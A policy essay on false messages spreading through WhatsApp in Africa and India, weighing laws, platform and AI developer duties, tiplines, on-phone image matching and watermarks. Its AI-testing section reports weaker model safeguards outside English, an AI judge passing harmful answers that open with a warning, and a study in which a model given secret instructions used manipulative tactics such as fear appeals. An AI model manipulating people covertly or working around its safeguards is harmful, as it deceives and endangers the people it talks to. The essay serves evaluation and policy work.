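The national laws most relevant to false messages mostly predate current AI and punish the sender. Nigeria's Cybercrimes Act, amended in 2024, sets a maximum prison sentence of three years for sending a message online that one knows is false in order to cause a breakdown of law and order or put someone's life at risk. South Africa's Electoral Act forbids publishing false information to influence an election, which could cover the fake Trump endorsement that people passed between political groups in 2024. A 2021 law in Zimbabwe allows up to five years in prison for sending a message one knows is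 false, intending to cause harm.

Police can enforce these laws in encrypted chats without WhatsApp's help, because any member of a group can show them a message on her own phone. The laws should not apply to most people who forward rumours, since someone who believes a story doesn't know it is false. But a user can't be sure the police will accept that she believed a message, especially if it criticises the government.

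Fear of punishment may also stop people from correcting rumours, as fear of reprisals did in the Zimbabwean groups that Mare and Munoriyarwa observed. Anyone who says that a story about the ruling party is false, or that an embarrassing one is true, has joined a political discussion.

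## What platforms and AI developers owe these communities

Most laws on false messages in private chats apply to the person who sends the message but not to the companies that helped make or deliver it. People who think those companies owe the recipients something argue that the companies contributed to the harm, profit from the users, are in the best position to help, and should protect people in poor countries as well as they protect people in rich ones.

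### Contributing to the harm

In 2017, BOOM investigated a video of a child being snatched from a street. Jency Jacob of BOOM recalls in *WhatsApp in the World* that it had been edited from a Pakistani public-service campaign about missing children. The fact-check went largely unnoticed, and people kept sharing the clip. Between April and July 2018, mobs provoked by kidnapping rumours killed 24 people in India, and in several cases the clip had helped to spread the fear.

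Other people made the clip and carried out the attacks, but WhatsApp designed the forward button that let users send the clip to many chats at once without showing where it came from. It later tightened the forwarding limit and labelled forwarded messages. The company is more clearly responsible for design choices like these than for each message a user sends. Scott Timcke, in the same collection, also warns against making platforms scapegoats for social problems that governments have neglected.

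An AI developer has more influence than a platform over what a message says, but less over how it spreads. If a user openly asks a chatbot for a fake flood warning and gets one, the developer has failed to prevent a foreseeable misuse. If the user asks for ten photo captions and hides their purpose, the developer has contributed little more than the maker of a word processor would. The developer contributes most when its own chatbot misleads someone in conversation, because it then both supplies and delivers the words.

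The maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never learn what people do with it. The maker could argue that whoever runs the model is to blame for misuse. That argument is fair when a campaign has deliberately removed the safeguards, but weaker when the safeguards never worked well in the campaign's language.

| Company | Can it see the message? | What can it do once the message is circulating? |
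|---|---|---|
| Messaging platform | Only if a user reports it | Limit forwarding, ban accounts |
| Developer that runs its own chatbot | Yes, when the chatbot writes it | Close the account, but not recall the message |
| Maker of an open-weight model | No, if others run the model | Almost nothing |

Meta appears in all three rows because it owns WhatsApp, runs Meta AI and has released the open-weight Llama models. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* similarly gives separate recommendations to companies that develop models, companies that build products on them and companies that use them.

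Often nobody can trace a harm to one company, a problem the philosopher Iris Marion Young considered when she wrote about sweatshops. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) argues that people have obligations of justice because they take part in social processes that produce injustice, even if they live under different governments. On this view, a company can owe help even if no one can prove that its product hurt a particular person. Advertisers, governments and ordinary users can owe help too. Young thought that those with more power over an unjust process, and those who gain more from it, should generally do more to change it.

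### Profit, power and equal treatment

Udupa and Wasserman accuse Meta of following a "predatory path" to new users in poorer countries. Their examples include Free Basics, which gave people free internet access but favoured Meta's own services and limited access to others. A company can't easily tell dissatisfied users to go elsewhere if it has worked to make itself hard to avoid.

Profit helps identify which companies should pay for safety, but it is less useful for deciding where they should spend the money. If companies spent in proportion to their revenue from each country, they would probably spend least per person in poor countries, where each user brings in less. The argument from profit also hardly applies to a developer that gives its model away. Timcke wants a treaty that would let countries extradite executives responsible for commercial crimes, because he expects unenforced guidelines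 to achieve little. A government that jails its critics could misuse such a treaty against a company that refused to identify them.

Jacob's demands depend more on what WhatsApp can do. He wants it to advertise tiplines to its users, let them report suspicious viral messages, and pass the reports to every verified tipline. WhatsApp could do this without reading private chats, because users would choose which messages to hand over. Mobile operators that exempt WhatsApp from data charges could help by exempting fact-checkers' websites too. Their duty seems weaker than WhatsApp's, though, because they didn't design the app through which the rumours spread.

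UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, supports the argument for equal treatment. According to Timcke, its guidelines ask platforms to offer consistent services in every region, including ways to report abuse in a user's own language. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, an international civil-society network, criticises Meta for cutting 8,000 jobs in 2026, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse. APC fears that people in politically unstable places will suffer most.

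But a company can also treat everyone equally by cutting services for everyone. Meta has ended its US fact-checking programme, and it could do the same everywhere. Estado de Minas' *Rede de verificadores da América Latina pede à Meta que não substitua* (2026) reports that a network of Latin American fact-checkers asked the company not to replace professional fact-checking. Equal treatment therefore needs a minimum standard, such as a tipline that answers in every widely spoken language.

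The UN's principles on business and human rights give governments the duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, according to a United Nations report on AI. Companies have their own responsibility to respect human rights. Udupa (2025), in *Extreme Speech in Encrypted Messaging*, asks messaging platforms to meet this responsibility by continually assessing the risks in each country where they operate.

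### Testing AI in the languages people use

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but these safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern from a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices, including Kenya's. They put up to 699 prompts to two open-weight models in each of ten languages, among them Kiswahili and Telugu. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English.

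*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap for another open-weight model in languages including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. The gap seems smaller than one researchers measured in 2023. All three models are old, so these results don't show how large the gap is in current models.

A developer could save money by using a second AI to judge the answers. But in the joint test, the AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15% of the Telugu answers. Across languages, the most common reason for disagreement was that the judge accepted harmful answers because they began with a warning.

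Human reviewers need not cost a large company much. If a translator takes ten minutes to adapt each of the 699 prompts, and a reviewer takes three minutes to check each of the 1,398 answers from two models, the work takes less than 200 hours per language. A better test, with several reviewers and repeated runs, might take ten times as long, or about one person's working year.

Persuasion costs more to test, because developers have to recruit people and see whether they change their minds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, including 2,762 Indians, to test Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one option, while others read one-sided information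 cards. Afterwards, participants could take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

The researchers found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and British or American ones. On policy and health, Indians were less likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but more likely to commit to an action or give up money. These comparisons measure how often people in each country changed their views or acted, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards. Still, testing only British users would have given a developer a poor basis for predicting how Indians would respond.

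Developers also can't replace these trials by counting manipulative phrases. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, it did so in 30.3% of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Yet telling it to manipulate made it no more successful on policy. The participants came from crowd-working sites, so a trial in rural Bihar might produce different results.

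It also matters who runs the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African AI evaluation projects and three joint tests by AI safety institutes. African researchers often contributed data, languages and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing and the rules. Kenya's institute, the only African one in the joint tests, moved from judging answers to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model.

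If a laboratory depends on computing credits that a developer can withdraw, it has a reason to avoid embarrassing that developer. A duty to test should therefore guarantee local researchers access and the right to publish what they find.

Developers might respond to strict testing rules by dropping support for smaller languages. That would make their products less useful to honest users without reliably stopping misuse. One model in the joint test, for example, listed English as its only official language but could still answer in others.

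### Paying for tiplines without buying verdicts

Tiplines need money mostly to pay staff. Africa Check has answered messages to its South African WhatsApp line by hand. It has also sent a fact-checking podcast to over 5,000 subscribers through broadcast lists that hold at most 256 people each. Cayley Clifford of Africa Check writes in *WhatsApp in the World* that the staff chose not to automate the service because personal replies build rapport.

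During a state election in late 2022, BOOM invited volunteers to join WhatsApp groups and report rumours as they appeared. According to Jacob, this helped BOOM spot false messages before they went viral, but members expected quick answers and the small team found the work exhausting.

Funding for this work is uncertain. Meta's share of the average organisation's income fell from 45.5% to about a third in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers*. About nine in ten organisations in the network's survey got more than 24% of their income from a single source. Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* found nearly 160 projects in Meta's programme, about a third of all active fact-checking projects. At a conference in June 2026, fact-checkers appealed to absent platforms to "rejoin us", according to PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges*.

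AI developers have their own reason to help fund fact-checking. In Full Fact's tests, several chatbots gave correct answers only after Full Fact had published an article on the claim. A company whose product relies on this work benefits when it continues, and can reasonably pay for some of it.

Company money can influence fact-checkers even if no one tells them what to conclude. An organisation that gets a third of its income from Meta may hesitate to investigate a claim about Meta. It may also prioritise claims it is paid to check over those tipline users ask about.

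An independent fund could reduce this pressure. Companies would pay in according to their size and commit for several years, while trustees with no ties to them would choose the recipients. A company could then no longer cut off an organisation's funding the week after a critical article appeared. The trustees would need to avoid paying a flat rate per answer, since that would reward tiplines for sending old fact-checks in Hindi or English instead of researching a new rumour in Telugu.

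Public money creates a similar conflict of interest. In 2023, India's government changed its internet rules so that platforms risked legal liability if they left up posts about the government that an official fact-checking unit had called false. Journalists' associations and others challenged the change, and the Bombay High Court struck it down in 2024. A fund that accepted government money would need the same protection from ministers as from companies.

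### Matching known falsehoods on the phone

Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, proposed a way to warn users about known false images without sending their messages to WhatsApp:

1. WhatsApp calculates a fingerprint for each image that fact-checkers have rated false.
2. It sends the list of fingerprints to every phone and updates it regularly.
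3. When someone is about to send an image, the app compares its fingerprint with the list. If they match, the app warns the sender or blocks the image.
4. Otherwise, the app encrypts and sends the image as usual.
5. The recipient's phone decrypts the image and checks it against its own list.
6. If there is a match, the phone shows a warning that says where to find the fact-check. It can also stop the recipient from forwarding the image.

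To estimate how much this could help, the researchers collected images from 414 public political groups in Brazil and 4,250 in India around the 2018 and 2019 elections. They found 135 false images in the Brazilian groups and 205 in the Indian ones. In Brazil, 40.7% of the 2,209 shares of these images came after a fact-checker had debunked them. In India, it was 82.2% of 2,944 shares, or 71.7% excluding one image that people shared more than a thousand times.

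These percentages are the most the system could have prevented, assuming every phone had an up-to-date list and everyone obeyed the warnings. In Offer-Westort and colleagues' experiment in Kenya and Nigeria, fact-checkers' labels made no detectable difference to what people said they would share. Blocking the images would work better than warning people, but it would make mistakes more serious. Reis and colleagues cite a 2017 figure of 4.5 billion images a day on WhatsApp. If the system wrongly matched one in a million, it would block 4,500 images a day by mistake.

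The system suits old photos with false captions, which fact-checkers see again and again. It offers much less protection against newly generated pictures.

The list would fit on a cheap phone, since each fingerprint is 32 bytes and 100,000 of them would need about 3.2 megabytes. Software that tried to recognise new fakes on the phone would need far more memory, and phones are getting more expensive (*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December 2026). Poor families might not be able to afford phones that could run it.

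The main objection is surveillance. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by a group of security researchers, describes scanning on the phone as a way around encryption, because the software examines messages before encryption or after decryption. The US digital rights group EFF has warned that once messaging apps can scan for one kind of content, others will want them to scan for more. One of its examples was a proposal for a WhatsApp list of known rumours.

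Reis and colleagues point out that WhatsApp would not see the images, but they also suggest that it could keep statistics about users who repeatedly send false ones, which would require phones to send reports about their owners. Even without those reports, a government could order WhatsApp to add a photograph of police beating protesters to the list of false images. Users wouldn't notice, because a fingerprint doesn't show what is in the picture. In India, removal orders with a three-hour deadline can't currently reach private chats, but with this system they could reach every phone in the country that has WhatsApp.

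WhatsApp could reduce the danger by linking every fingerprint to a published fact-check, requiring approval from several fact-checkers, and limiting the system to warnings that users can turn off. But a court or government could later order it to drop these protections. The risk probably outweighs the benefit in places like Zimbabwe, where people already fear reprisals for political messages. The benefit will shrink everywhere as newly generated images replace recycled ones.

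In *Content Moderation for End to End Encrypted Messaging*, Mayer (2019) distinguishes this kind of automatic detection from user reports. A button that sent a message to a tipline of the user's choice would count as a user report and would not require WhatsApp to scan anything. Organised groups could flood the tiplines with false reports, as Udupa notes they already do with other reporting systems. The button would also not help people who don't doubt a message, whereas automatic matching would warn them too.

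### Marks that survive forwarding

A label showing that a picture or recording is AI-generated could also reach people who don't doubt that it is real. But the AI developer would have to embed a durable watermark, and WhatsApp would have to detect it on the recipient's phone and display the label.

The companies could test cheaply whether such marks survive forwarding. They could send several thousand marked pictures, videos and voice notes through WhatsApp, forward each one five times, take screenshots of some, and publish the share of marks that survived. The test should include cheap phones and slow connections, because people using them may be more likely to send compressed files.

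Looking for a watermark is still scanning, though it is narrower than checking for banned pictures. The mark should identify the AI tool, not the person who used it. Otherwise, a government could use it to find whoever made a satirical picture of the president.

Labels could also mislead people who get used to them into assuming that an unlabelled picture is genuine, when it could be an old photo with a false caption. Most AI images in the Uttar Pradesh sample were harmless, so people might also learn to ignore the labels. Daepp and colleagues found that some Indian creators already label their AI images. A duty to mark AI images would change little for them, and determined deceivers would look for a tool that doesn't add marks. The duty would mainly catch careless users of popular tools, but it may still be worthwhile because adding the mark takes so little effort.

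### Data for local researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from large platforms, but it covers only risks within the EU, so it gives a researcher in Lagos no right to data for a study of a Nigerian election. Even in Europe, *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and gaps in the data Meta provides. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) adds that regional and financial obstacles make access more unequal.

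Researchers who study WhatsApp mostly have to collect messages themselves. Over 18 months, Nicholas Micallef and colleagues gathered more than six million messages from about 1,200 public groups, as they describe in *WhatsApp in the World*. Changes to the app and WhatsApp's measures against automated accounts repeatedly disrupted this work. WhatsApp could exempt approved researchers from these measures in groups that anyone can join.

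Udupa recommends that platforms give researchers access to viral content, such as private messages labelled "forwarded many times". WhatsApp can't hand these over because it can't read them. Users would have to donate them, or phones would have to report them automatically, which would bring back the surveillance problem.

The company announced a fall in highly forwarded messages in 2020, so it could presumably still publish monthly counts of them for each country. Anthropic has already reported how often US users discuss elections with Claude. AI developers could publish the same figure for India, Brazil and Nigeria, along with their models' error rates in those countries' main languages.

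Archives of donated messages can put people at risk. Udupa and Wasserman describe checkpoints in Cameroon's English-speaking regions where officials search travellers' phones for "incendiary" messages. Police could demand a university's archive for the same purpose. Storing it abroad would make that harder, but would also leave foreign institutions in control of the data, the problem Adan and colleagues found in AI testing. Local researchers could keep control of the data and reduce the risk by removing names and phone numbers immediately and deleting the original messages as soon as they have coded them.

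### When companies threaten to leave

If a country makes these duties too burdensome, companies may withdraw their services. In 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for iCloud storage in the UK after the government demanded access to encrypted data. Udupa reports that the government later backed down. But Apple withdrew only that feature and kept selling phones. It was also resisting a demand to weaken its users' security, and of the duties discussed here, only scanning on the phone raises a similar objection.

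WhatsApp's threat to leave India was also about encryption. The company seems much less likely to give up its largest market to avoid paying for translators and tiplines. A small African country has less bargaining power, and if WhatsApp left, its people would lose an app that families, churches and fact-checkers depend on. States have also cut people off themselves, as when Brazilian courts temporarily blocked WhatsApp in 2015 and 2016, and when Uganda and Zambia blocked online platforms during elections.

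Lawmakers can lower the risk by scaling duties to a company's size and number of users. A small team that gives away an open-weight model can't pay for a trial with thousands of people, but it could run the model on the prompts the institutes have published from the joint test. Governments could also share the work of testing. Kenya and Tanzania could use the same Swahili test, and Brazil, Angola and Mozambique could share one in Portuguese, as long as local people adapted the names, laws and rumours for each country.
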